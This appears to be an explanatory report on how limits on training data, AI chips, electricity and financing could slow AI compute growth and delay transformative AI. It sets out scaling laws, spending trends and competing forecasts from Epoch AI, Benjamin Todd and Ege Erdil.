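# How shortages of training data, chips and electricity could delay transformative AI

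## How AI progress depends on data, chips and electricity

Artificial intelligence has become more capable since about 2010 largely because developers have trained it with more data, chips and electricity nearly every year. All three inputs are limited. People have written only so much text, a small number of factories make the most advanced chips, and the biggest data centers draw as much power as a city. A shortage of any one of them could slow AI progress and delay AI's largest effects on the world by years or even decades.

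Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Forecasters define that threshold differently. Some count AI as transformative once world output grows several times faster than it does now. Others ask when AI could do nearly all the work that people do remotely at a computer. Thomas Kwa's February 2026 forecast for METR, an organization that tests what AI models can do, uses the automation of 99% of AI research and development as its milestone. These milestones need different amounts of hardware. One company might automate its own research with the chips it already rents, but AI that does much of the world's office work needs enough chips and power to run at that scale.

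### Training, inference and scaling laws

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed recipe for multiplying and adding them. It reads and writes text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text or other data, and a program adjusts the parameters after each batch of guesses. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, such as programming problems, and the program adjusts the parameters according to how well it did. Pretraining uses up human writing, while reinforcement learning depends more on tasks that can be scored and on a great deal of calculation, since the model has to produce every attempt itself. Running the trained model to do work is called inference.

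Researchers count calculation in FLOP, floating-point operations, each of them a single step of arithmetic such as one multiplication. Compute is the amount of calculation available to train or run AI, whether counted in FLOP or in chips. A rule of thumb in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) links it to the size of the model and of its data:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, and in about four more operations when the program works out how to adjust it. Chinchilla, a 2022 model from the laboratory DeepMind, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text, so its training took about 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion = 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, a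 research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, was for xAI's Grok 4 and used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some 850 times as much as Chinchilla's.

Inference needs only the first two of the six operations, so a model of Chinchilla's size would use about 140 billion FLOP per token, or about 100 trillion for an answer of 700 tokens. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) gives roughly the same figure for a chatbot's response. Each answer takes a tiny amount of compute next to a training run, but together they take a large share. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to serving users and half to research and training. For the three developers with usable figures, the final training runs that produced their models took less than a quarter of the spending on research compute, and experiments and abandoned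 models took the rest.

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts how far a model's error will fall as its developers add parameters and data. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. One of their methods was to fit an equation of this form:

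error = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the error that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, since text can't be predicted perfectly. A, B, α and β are fitted constants. Adding parameters shrinks only the middle term, so enlarging a model without adding text brings smaller and smaller gains. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that, to make the best use of compute, developers should increase parameters and tokens in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. To test this, they built Chinchilla, which used the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but had a quarter of the parameters and four times the data. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tasks. Other teams have since found the same near-equal proportion, according to *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), though one of them found that higher-quality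 text lowers the best number of tokens per parameter.

Training compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so if both grow at the same rate, tokens grow as the square root of compute. A hundredfold increase in compute then requires ten times as much text. A training run with as much compute as Grok 4's would need about 41 trillion tokens if all of that compute went to pretraining at 20 tokens per parameter. Many developers deliberately go well above that ratio, which requires still more text, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run.

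### Where growth in compute comes from

AI chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* compares chips by the peak number of 8-bit operations each can perform per second. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The peak figures come from specification sheets, and chips in use can fall well short of them.

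The simplest way to break down growth in compute is as growth in spending multiplied by growth in performance per dollar. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar rose by about 49% a year between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025, in spurts as new generations of chips arrived. Its quarterly figures add up to about $120 billion spent on AI chips in 2024 and about $196 billion in 2025, in constant dollars. Spending therefore grew 1.6-fold while performance per dollar rose 91%, so the chips bought in 2025 had about 3.1 times the computing power of those bought in 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that newly installed compute, measured in H100-equivalents, grew 2.7-fold over the same year, so the two methods agree only roughly. Spending has grown faster at the leading developers than in the industry as a whole. Anthropic, the company that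 makes Claude, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

The same growth in compute is also the product of growth in the number of chips made, the performance of each chip and the share that goes to one developer. Performance per chip has risen about 1.6-fold a year since 2015, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), while the computing capacity that chipmakers add each quarter has recently grown about 2.5-fold a year. This implies that the number of chips made has grown about 1.6-fold a year. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its compute in 2025 while the world's stock tripled. It did so by increasing its share, which was still only 10% to 15% of the AI compute in operation at the end of that year. A developer can outgrow the industry in this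 way only until its share reaches 100%, after which its compute can grow only as fast as the world's.

### A stock, a rate and a waiting time

Developers can use up the supply of human-written text. Ostrovsky describes the training data of a modern language model as already a significant share of all the text on the internet. People write more every day, but the supply grows far more slowly than demand. Because demand grows exponentially, even a large new source of text would delay a shortage only briefly. If compute rises fivefold a year and the need for text rises with its square root, or about 2.2-fold a year, a second internet as large as the current one would delay the shortage by about ten months.

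The supply of AI chips is limited by how fast they can be made. Companies such as Nvidia and Google design them, and TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced ones. Each AI processor sits beside high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips that feed it data quickly. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) supply this memory. TSMC then joins the processor and memory into one AI chip, a step known as advanced packaging. TSMC calls its version CoWoS. A shortage at any of these steps, as has happened with memory, reduces the number of finished chips. More factories would help, but a new one can cost tens of billions of dollars and take several years to build, and chipmakers expand cautiously because they fear demand will collapse, as Fortune (2026) reported.

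Even if chip production stopped growing, the total stock of chips would keep rising because older chips keep working. Buyers had acquired about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, roughly 13 million of them in that year. If sales had then stayed at 13 million a year, the total would have grown by about 65% in 2026 and 40% in 2027, a sharp slowdown from 2025, when it nearly tripled.

Getting more electricity mostly takes time. Utilities and power companies know how to generate more, and no fixed stock limits them, but projects have long lead times (the time between deciding to build something and having it in use). Much of that time can be spent on interconnection, which is the study, approval and equipment needed to join a power plant or a large user to the grid. Ostrovsky names grid connections as the bottleneck for AI companies and describes how they have avoided it by generating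 power at the data center, which is called on-site generation or behind-the-meter power. This power usually comes from natural gas. xAI used gas turbines to bring a 140-megawatt data center online in 122 days.

Grid planners focus on the hours of the year when supply is tightest, so they credit each plant only with the part of its rated output they can count on in those hours, which is called its accredited capacity. A large solar farm may earn little credit on a grid where supply is tightest on winter evenings. A region can therefore build a lot of rated capacity and still have little accredited capacity to spare for a data center that runs day and night.

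How much the wait for a grid connection delays a data center depends on how early the developer joins the queue. If the wait is four years, a company that plans four years ahead can still open on time, while one that plans two years ahead opens two years late. The wait can also leave existing chips unused. An AI chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, and Epoch AI multiplies the chips' own draw by 2.5 to allow for servers, networking, cooling and other equipment. A million such chips would therefore need about 2.5 gigawatts. Better chips only partly ease the problem. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the improvement in their energy efficiency at about 40% a year, well below the growth rate of compute.

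### What counts as a delay

Here, "delay" means how many years later transformative AI arrives than it would if data, chips and power kept growing at their recent pace. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a plausible range of four to six. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that training compute has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010, mainly because developers built larger machines, which by 2025 had more than 100,000 chips and cost billions of dollars.

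Suppose, for illustration, that transformative AI needs a training run a thousand times larger than today's largest. If training runs grow fivefold a year, developers get there in 4.3 years. If a shortage cuts growth to 2.5-fold, they need 7.5 years, a delay of a little over three years. Nobody knows the true multiple, and this calculation leaves out better algorithms, which reduce the compute needed for a given ability. Fivefold growth is also only a baseline for comparison, since no input can grow that fast indefinitely. A real limit on an input causes no delay if transformative AI arrives before the limit takes hold.

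Judging whether AI progress itself has slowed requires a measure of what models can do. This report most often uses the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates it by fitting a curve to a model's success on tasks that take skilled professionals different amounts of time. The time horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long an AI can work unattended. Most of the tasks are self-contained problems in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, so a time horizon of eight hours does not mean that a model can do an employee's day of work.

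### AI computing in late 2026

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, doubling about every 3.6 months. By the end of 2025, the latest date with firm totals, companies had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s. Running them all at once would have taken about 30 gigawatts, close to New York State's peak demand. Compute capacity has since grown 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, and data centers' power needs have been roughly doubling annually. At those rates, the totals for the end of 2026 would be around 50 million H100-equivalents and 60 gigawatts. Epoch AI also found that the capacity added each quarter is still growing about 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The computing capacity of the largest single site has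 doubled every seven months since August 2024.

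## The case that physical limits will delay transformative AI

Most people who expect a delay think AI computing will keep growing, but more slowly. They argue that it has grown so fast partly because developers have taken steps they can't repeat for long, such as multiplying their spending every year, renting data centers that other companies have already built and taking a larger share of the world's chips. Once those options run out, compute can grow only as fast as engineers improve chips and builders add factories and power plants. If transformative AI needs far more compute than developers have by then, the remaining wait could lengthen from years to decades.

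### When spending stops rising

OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 Nvidia A100 chips. For 2026, it planned to run 400,000 to 500,000 of Nvidia's much faster Blackwell chips in Abilene, Texas. That is about 160 times the computing power in four years, or about 3.55-fold growth a year. Computing power per dollar improved only about 1.4-fold a year over the same period, so most of the growth came from spending. The largest training systems cost $4 billion to $5 billion in 2024, and the Abilene system would cost $22 billion to $28 billion. At that pace, the largest system would cost about $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. A very rich company could perhaps afford the 2028 system, but the 2030 system is probably out of reach unless AI has become an enormous commercial success by then.

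Suppose spending levels off in 2028, when the largest system would have about 2,000 times the computing power of the one that trained GPT-4. The time needed for another 2,000-fold increase depends on how much yearly growth is left:

years needed = log(2,000) / log(yearly growth)

| Yearly growth in compute | Assumption | Years for a 2,000-fold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 3.55-fold | Spending keeps rising as before | 6 |
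| 1.55-fold | Spending rises 10% a year, performance per dollar 1.4-fold | 17 |
| 1.49-fold | Spending stays flat, performance per dollar improves as it did from 2023 to 2025 | 19 |
| 1.4-fold | Spending stays flat, performance per dollar improves 1.4-fold | 23 |

On the slowest assumption, the second increase would take until about 2050, compared with 2034 under the old trend. The 1.55-fold figure also follows if chip production grows about 1.3-fold a year and the performance of each chip grows about 1.2-fold.

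Chip designers such as Nvidia make a large profit on each sale, so competition could cut the price of a system. But that saving can happen only once, and even eliminating the whole profit would bring the 2,000-fold increase forward by less than three years. Flat spending could also slow improvements in performance per dollar, because chip sales pay for research into better chips, so the increase might take longer than the table shows.

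All of this depends on AI failing to earn enough to keep spending rising. That was easy to imagine in early 2025, partly because nobody outside the leading developers knew whether reinforcement learning would keep working at larger scale. Reinforcement learning now takes up most training compute, and revenue has risen sharply. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined annualized revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI at $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. It also notes that if that revenue kept tripling every year, it would match the size of today's world economy in about six years. Strong revenue therefore delays the point at which spending has to level off, perhaps by several years, but spending will still have to level off eventually unless AI transforms the economy first.

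### Longer waits at larger scale

Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued in 2025 that compute would slow down even while investors were still willing to pay for more. Nobody knows what a vastly larger AI system would earn. Investors will therefore prefer to scale up about tenfold, watch what the result brings in, and only then decide on the next step. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief. Each larger step also takes longer to build, so investors wait longer for the evidence they want. Edelman and Ho estimated the lead times as follows:

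| Main constraint | Developer's investment in compute | Estimated lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | About 0 years |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 0.5 years |
| Constructing a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Constructing a very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Significantly upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
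| Building a new cutting-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

The last row applies once a developer wants tens or hundreds of millions of chips, far more than existing factories can make. TSMC produced 1 to 2 million H100s in 2024. Across the whole range, lead times rise by roughly a year for each tenfold increase in investment.

Edelman and Ho applied this to OpenAI, which in 2025 had a little over $15 billion worth of compute and had been increasing it about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster in about 2030. With the longer lead times, the date slips to about 2035. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes fewer than two tenfold steps, so a company that ordered everything in advance would lose only about two years. The delay is five years because the waits accumulate, as each round of investment can't start until the previous one has shown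 a return.

Edelman and Ho name several weak points in the two halves of the argument. Better benchmarks might let investors judge returns without waiting for a product. Developers can apply for permits before they have the money. xAI built its Colossus data center in 122 days, although a project of that size typically takes one to two years. The added wait per tenfold increase could be half as long as they estimated. They also stress that their forecast covers a developer's total compute, and that training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two if developers gave training a larger share of that compute.

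Spending on compute has so far accelerated. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (November 2026), found that OpenAI's spending on compute is tripling each year and Anthropic's is quadrupling. If OpenAI's compute kept tripling each year from its 2025 level, it would reach the trillion-dollar mark in about 2029, before accounting for lead times. The two companies now spend tens of billions of dollars a year, and Edelman and Ho expected waits of two to three years to hold them back at that scale.

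The waits haven't had that effect partly because developers can rent data centers that other companies have already built. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's first Colossus data center, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of the second, for up to $15 billion a year. Planning and building a new site of that size would have taken Anthropic years. Developers can do this only while other companies have large data centers they are willing to give up, and the industry as a whole still has to wait for new ones to be built.

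### Borrowing before the revenue arrives

Longer lead times also make projects harder to finance, since a developer has to commit money years before it knows what its models will earn. According to Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem*, Anthropic's filings show that it expects to spend more than $895 billion in the coming years, mostly on infrastructure, and about $448 billion of that before the end of 2030. That $448 billion averages a little over $100 billion a year, while Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or $68 billion annualized. Much of that revenue comes from customers who pay for what they use, without a long-term contract. Computing costs rose to 58% of revenue in the same quarter, according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*.

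Lenders have nevertheless moved faster than Edelman and Ho expected investors to. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building program that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. About $15 billion, lent before construction began, pays for five data center projects. Another $34.5 billion buys Google's TPU chips for a company set up to lease them to Anthropic for five years. The lenders release this money in about 16 stages as equipment arrives, so the value of the hardware they could seize always roughly matches what they have lent. Late equipment therefore delays the borrowing too, but lenders do not wait for a finished system to earn money before they pay for the next one.

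Much of investors' confidence comes from companies with longer track records than Anthropic's. Broadcom, which profits from every TPU system, has promised to cover most losses on $30 billion of the chip debt, and Google gives similar support to the data center projects. The largest part of the debt with Broadcom's support pays 5.75% interest. Investors asked for 8.5% on the $4.5 billion without that support, though that part would also be repaid after the rest. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute. It could become one later, because suppliers can guarantee only so much debt and the big cloud companies are running short of spare cash. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* includes a June 2026 projection that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter.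 After that, they would have to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares to keep expanding.

### A growing share of the world's chips

A developer can't rent more chips than exist, even with unlimited credit. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025, and calculated how soon they could become unable to increase that share.

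You's example starts with two developers that hold 20% between them. They quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples, so their share rises by a third annually:

share after t years = 20% × (4/3)^t

It reaches about 41% after two and a half years, 84% after five, and 100% after about five years and seven months. Long before then, the two would have to outbid Google, Meta and everyone else for chips that those companies have mostly bought or reserved under long contracts. If Google, Meta and xAI try to grow at the same pace, the limit would arrive sooner. You estimates that the five developers' combined share is somewhat less than half, and at this rate a 50% share would reach 100% in about two and a half years.

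To keep the leading developers' compute growing fourfold a year after that, the world would have to more than double its spending on AI chips and data centers every year, even as computing gets cheaper. Josh You expected that spending to approach $1 trillion a year during 2026, almost 1% of world output. If it were $1 trillion in 2027 and only doubled each year, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030. He thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI had begun to accelerate the whole economy dramatically.

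You also warns against expecting progress to stop suddenly in 2029. The stock of chips would keep growing for years under flat spending, new chips would still be better than old ones, and researchers can improve models on a fixed amount of compute. The estimates of each developer's share are rough, because You doesn't know exactly how much of the compute sold by the end of 2025 was already running. If chips took six months to go into service instead of three, the total in operation was about 12 million H100-equivalents rather than 16 million.

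Growth in the world's total AI computing capacity has slowed somewhat. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, gives an average of about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, but the latest yearly figure is 2.6-fold. Growth is unlikely to recover on current trends, because the capacity added each quarter is growing only about 2.5-fold a year, and the total's growth must settle toward that rate as old chips become a smaller part of it. Anthropic's and OpenAI's spending has meanwhile grown three- to fourfold a year. Part of that increase went to higher prices, as the cost of renting a chip for an hour rose about 30% in early 2026. Even so, the two companies are probably still gaining share of the world's capacity, and so still using up the room to grow that You describes.

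### "Soon or much later"

If compute growth slows around 2030, the chance of reaching transformative AI in any given year should fall too. Benjamin Todd makes this argument in *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, which the careers-advice organization 80,000 Hours published in March 2025 and updated in October 2026. Todd writes about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that does almost all cognitive tasks better than people. That is a higher bar than some definitions of transformative AI, but the same reasoning applies.

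If nobody knows how much compute transformative AI requires, and each further tenfold increase is equally likely to be the one that suffices, the chance of reaching it in a given year depends on how much of a tenfold increase developers complete that year. Measured in logarithms, threefold annual growth covers about 48% of a tenfold increase, and growth of 50% a year covers about 18%. A slowdown from the first rate to the second around 2030 would therefore cut the yearly chance by almost two thirds.

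Todd takes the 50% figure from the supply of chipmaking equipment. AI chips already use about half of TSMC's most advanced capacity, so their production can't keep growing for much longer by taking capacity from phone chips. After that, output depends on new factories, which need lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Todd thinks that even if ASML makes as many machines as it can, world chip production might rise by only 20% a year from 2029. With chips improving by 30% a year, the total computing power of the chips made each year would grow by 56% (1.2 × 1.3 = 1.56). Progress that used to take two years would then take three to five. The number of AI researchers can't keep multiplying either, and if its growth slows at the same time, the same progress could take five to seven years.

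Todd very roughly gives a 40% chance that transformative AI arrives within the next few years, a 30% chance that it arrives later but before 2036, and a 30% chance to everything else, including a wait of decades. If "the next few years" means by the end of 2029, the yearly chance is about 15% until then and about 11% from 2030 to 2035. That is a smaller drop than "soon or much later" suggests. Todd allows that AI may be close to the threshold when compute growth slows, in which case a few more years of slower growth would be enough to reach it. Todd says the estimates can shift by 25 percentage points depending on the day.

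The argument also relies on AI abilities depending closely on compute. If better algorithms can make up for scarce hardware, as is possible in some models of AI time horizons, the yearly chance of transformative AI need not fall much. Todd thinks slower compute growth would also slow algorithmic progress, because researchers need compute for their experiments. But if AI systems were by then doing much of the research, progress could continue or even speed up. The 2026 results make this look more likely than when Todd first wrote. In August 2025 Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but models had nearly solved it by that September.

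### Erdil's longer timelines

*The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) gives a median estimate of about 20 years until AI can do all remote work, and a 30% chance that this happens within ten years. Only some of its reasons for this forecast concern physical inputs.

The other reasons would hold even if chips and power were unlimited. Erdil estimated that AI able to do all remote work would earn about $20 trillion a year, roughly what the world pays people for such work. Nvidia's revenue would have reached that level in seven to eight years if it had kept growing at the same percentage rate, but Erdil expected growth to slow, as it did for internet companies. Their revenue doubled every year in the 1990s but, after adjusting for inflation, doubled at most twice more in the following quarter century. Erdil also thought that the work of AI researchers is messier and harder to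 automate than coding tests suggest. Another reason was Moravec's paradox, the observation that some tasks that are easy for people are very hard for computers. Machines may do arithmetic billions of times faster than people and still have little advantage in ordinary office work.

The revenue forecast has fared badly so far. You and Bye found that Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined revenue roughly tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025 and grew even faster in the first seven months of 2026. They leave open whether this acceleration will last or is a spurt like the one that followed ChatGPT, this time caused by AI coding tools becoming good enough to use.

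Erdil's physical reasons have held up better. One is that AI research needs not only ideas but also chips to run experiments, so even a huge number of automated researchers would soon be waiting for hardware. But Erdil admitted that the arguments against a rapid takeoff through software alone "are not very strong", and gave about a 10% chance that algorithmic progress would become ten times faster within a decade without much more compute.

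The other is the amount of inference the work itself would take. Erdil assumed that AI will at first need at least as much compute as the brains of the people it replaces, and estimated that a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, close to the speed of one H100. All human brains together would then perform about 10²⁵ per second. Under Erdil's projection of chip prices, a dollar in 20 years would buy about 3 × 10²⁰ operations. Spending $10 trillion a year would buy 3 × 10³³ operations, or about 10²⁶ per second, ten times as many as all human brains perform.

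The same comparison gives an estimate of the delay from slower chip growth. At recent growth rates, the world will have around 50 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, about 1/200 of Erdil's figure for humanity. The stock would reach that figure in five and a half years if it kept growing 2.6-fold a year, but in twelve years if it grew 1.55-fold a year. The threshold could be far lower, because the estimate for the brain is very uncertain and remote workers are only a fraction of humanity. A lower threshold would shorten both times and the gap between them.

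Erdil also noticed that the AI industry earned only about $10,000 a year for each H100-equivalent in use, and that this figure hadn't risen since ChatGPT appeared, although models had become much better. It still doesn't seem to have risen. An estimate cited by You and Bye puts the whole generative AI market at nearly $200 billion a year in mid-2026, when the world had somewhere between 20 million and 50 million H100-equivalents. That works out at $4,000 to $10,000 each, though many of those chips do other work, such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see. If revenue can grow only about as fast as the number of chips, a shortage of chips would also reduce the money available to build more of them.

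## The case that the limits will be overcome in time

AI developers have run short of chips, memory and electricity since 2023, and so far they have overcome each shortage by spending more. People who expect little delay think this can continue until at least 2030. By then, they argue, transformative AI may already exist, or revenue from AI may be enough to pay for factories and power plants on a scale that seems implausible today.

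### Four limits on a training run in 2030

The most detailed argument comes from a study that Epoch AI published in August 2024. The largest training runs at the time had used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and training compute was growing about fourfold a year. Six more years at that rate would bring it to about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030. That would exceed the compute used to train GPT-4 by the same factor that GPT-4's exceeded that of GPT-2, a 2019 model that produced only rudimentary text. Epoch AI examined whether power, chips, data or latency (unavoidable delays inside the computation) would rule out a run of that size. It left open whether anyone would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars needed.

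| Limit | Supply available by 2030 | Largest possible run, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI based its power estimate on Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model that Meta trained on 16,000 H100s drawing 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would use 5,000 times as much computation. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, less precise arithmetic to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. The run would then need only about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or roughly 6 gigawatts. Epoch AI also projected that US data center capacity would grow from 40 to 90 gigawatts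 by 2030 and that other uses would take 60, leaving 30 for AI. If the biggest company held a third of that and put 80% of its share into one run, it would have 8 gigawatts, a little more than the run would need.

No single campus was likely to get that much, so the run would have to span several sites. This is feasible because the sites need to exchange results only once per batch of training text. Each exchange takes only about a tenth of a second, even around an 11,000-kilometer loop of optical fiber. Google had reportedly already trained its Gemini Ultra model in more than one data center.

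A run of this size would also need the equivalent of almost 20 million H100 chips. Epoch AI assumed that one developer could get at most about a fifth of the world's output, so chipmakers would have to supply about 100 million. Its median projection for chips allowed a run of 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The range for data is the widest because nobody knows how much text a second of video can replace. That range leaves out synthetic data, which AI models generate.

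A training run has to fit within all the limits, so the tightest one sets its maximum size. Power was the tightest limit, and its range for several sites centers on 2 × 10²⁹ on a logarithmic scale. Chips were the next tightest limit.

### The latency limit

A language model processes text through a series of layers. Each layer needs the output of the one before it, so adding chips can't make them all work at the same time. In training, the chips run a batch of text through all the layers to make predictions, then go back through them in reverse to work out the corrections. Only then can the program adjust the parameters and start on the next batch. This sets a minimum length for the run:

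minimum time = number of batches × number of layers × time per layer

Larger batches reduce the number of steps, but beyond a certain size, extra text in a batch does little to improve the adjustment made at each step. In one example, Epoch AI assumed batches of 60 million tokens and 120 microseconds per layer, most of which the chips spend passing results to each other. Under those assumptions, the largest model that developers could train in nine months has 700 trillion parameters. At 20 tokens per parameter, it would need 14 quadrillion tokens, or about 230 million batches. That leaves a tenth of a second for each batch, enough for about 850 layers, and the whole run would take 6 × 10³¹ FLOP.

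Epoch AI put the latency limit on training runs between 3 × 10³⁰ and 10³² FLOP, after allowing for slower communication between servers and for larger batches in larger models. Even the low end is 15 times its forecast for 2030. But if training compute kept growing fourfold a year, developers would reach the low end about two years later, so latency could matter in the 2030s unless engineers find ways to connect chips more directly or use larger batches.

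### How the forecast looks in late 2026

The supply of chips and power has grown at least as fast as Epoch AI assumed. Its study assumed that chip production would rise 30% to 100% a year and that the computing power of each chip would improve 44% a year, so the total computing power of new chips would grow 1.9- to 2.9-fold a year. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* puts the actual growth since 2024 at about 2.5-fold a year.

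Power for AI has grown years ahead of forecast. If recent growth has continued, the AI chips sold by the end of 2026 will need around 60 gigawatts at full load. About 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. That suggests the chips there will need roughly 43 gigawatts, compared with the 30 that Epoch AI expected in 2030. Some of those chips are not yet running, but the gap is large.

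Training runs have grown more slowly than supply. Extending the 2024 trend gives training runs of about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by the end of 2026, but the largest known run, for Grok 4, used 5 × 10²⁶. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including reinforcement learning. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) takes that figure from *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). In the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next, larger model will need about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which would be close to the 2024 trend.

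Final training runs take up only a fraction of what developers spend on research compute, so a shortage of hardware doesn't explain the smaller runs. Jaime Sevilla and Yafah Edelman of Epoch AI gave another reason in a 2025 podcast. They said that part of the fivefold yearly growth had come from longer runs, but that a developer that trains one model for more than about six months risks falling behind competitors with newer methods. Edelman estimated that growth would be 2.5- to 3-fold a year if runs stopped getting longer. Getting from Grok 4's level to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030 would require about 4.5-fold growth every year. The study may therefore be right about what is feasible and still overestimate how large developers' runs will be.

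### What could still slow growth before 2030

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a September 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, again found that training runs could reach about 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030. The possible causes of a slowdown it took most seriously were a loss of investor confidence, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy. It considered investment the biggest uncertainty because the technical obstacles all looked surmountable until 2030 if funding continued. Power was the hardest of these obstacles. On trend, the largest run would draw about 10 gigawatts, and Epoch AI acknowledged that it might be impossible to arrange more than a few gigawatts in time.

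Some of Epoch AI's figures are harder to reconcile with its conclusion. It expected training compute to grow four- to fivefold a year and the world's installed AI computing capacity to grow 2.3-fold. A leading training run used about 2.5% of that capacity, and Epoch AI treated the rest as room to grow. But if runs don't get longer, fourfold growth would take one run's share to about 40% by 2030, and fivefold growth would take it past 100%. Capacity has lately grown 2.6-fold a year, which would lower those shares to about 20% and 65%. Even 20% would be a lot for one developer to put into a single model.

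### What money can do about a shortage

Optimists argue that AI companies can pay far more than other users for a scarce input, such as electricity, when it costs little compared with what it lets them earn. In 2024, an H100 chip cost about $30,000 and, with its supporting equipment, drew 1.7 kilowatts. At the 8.7 cents per kilowatt-hour that data centers typically paid, a year of continuous use cost about $1,300. A company that paid twice the usual price would spend another $1,300 a year to keep a $30,000 chip running. An aluminum smelter, which spends much of its budget on electricity, couldn't match that. Epoch AI calculated that building and fueling new gas plants would add only about 20% to the cost of the chips, or 40% by 2030 as computing gets cheaper.

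High prices also make substitutes worth using. Developers who can't wait for a grid connection generate power on site, and those who can't get enough Nvidia chips buy Google's TPUs. Bogaart and colleagues reported that Broadcom, which helps make TPUs, doubled the computing power it shipped in a single quarter of 2026. Developers can also get more work out of each chip. According to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

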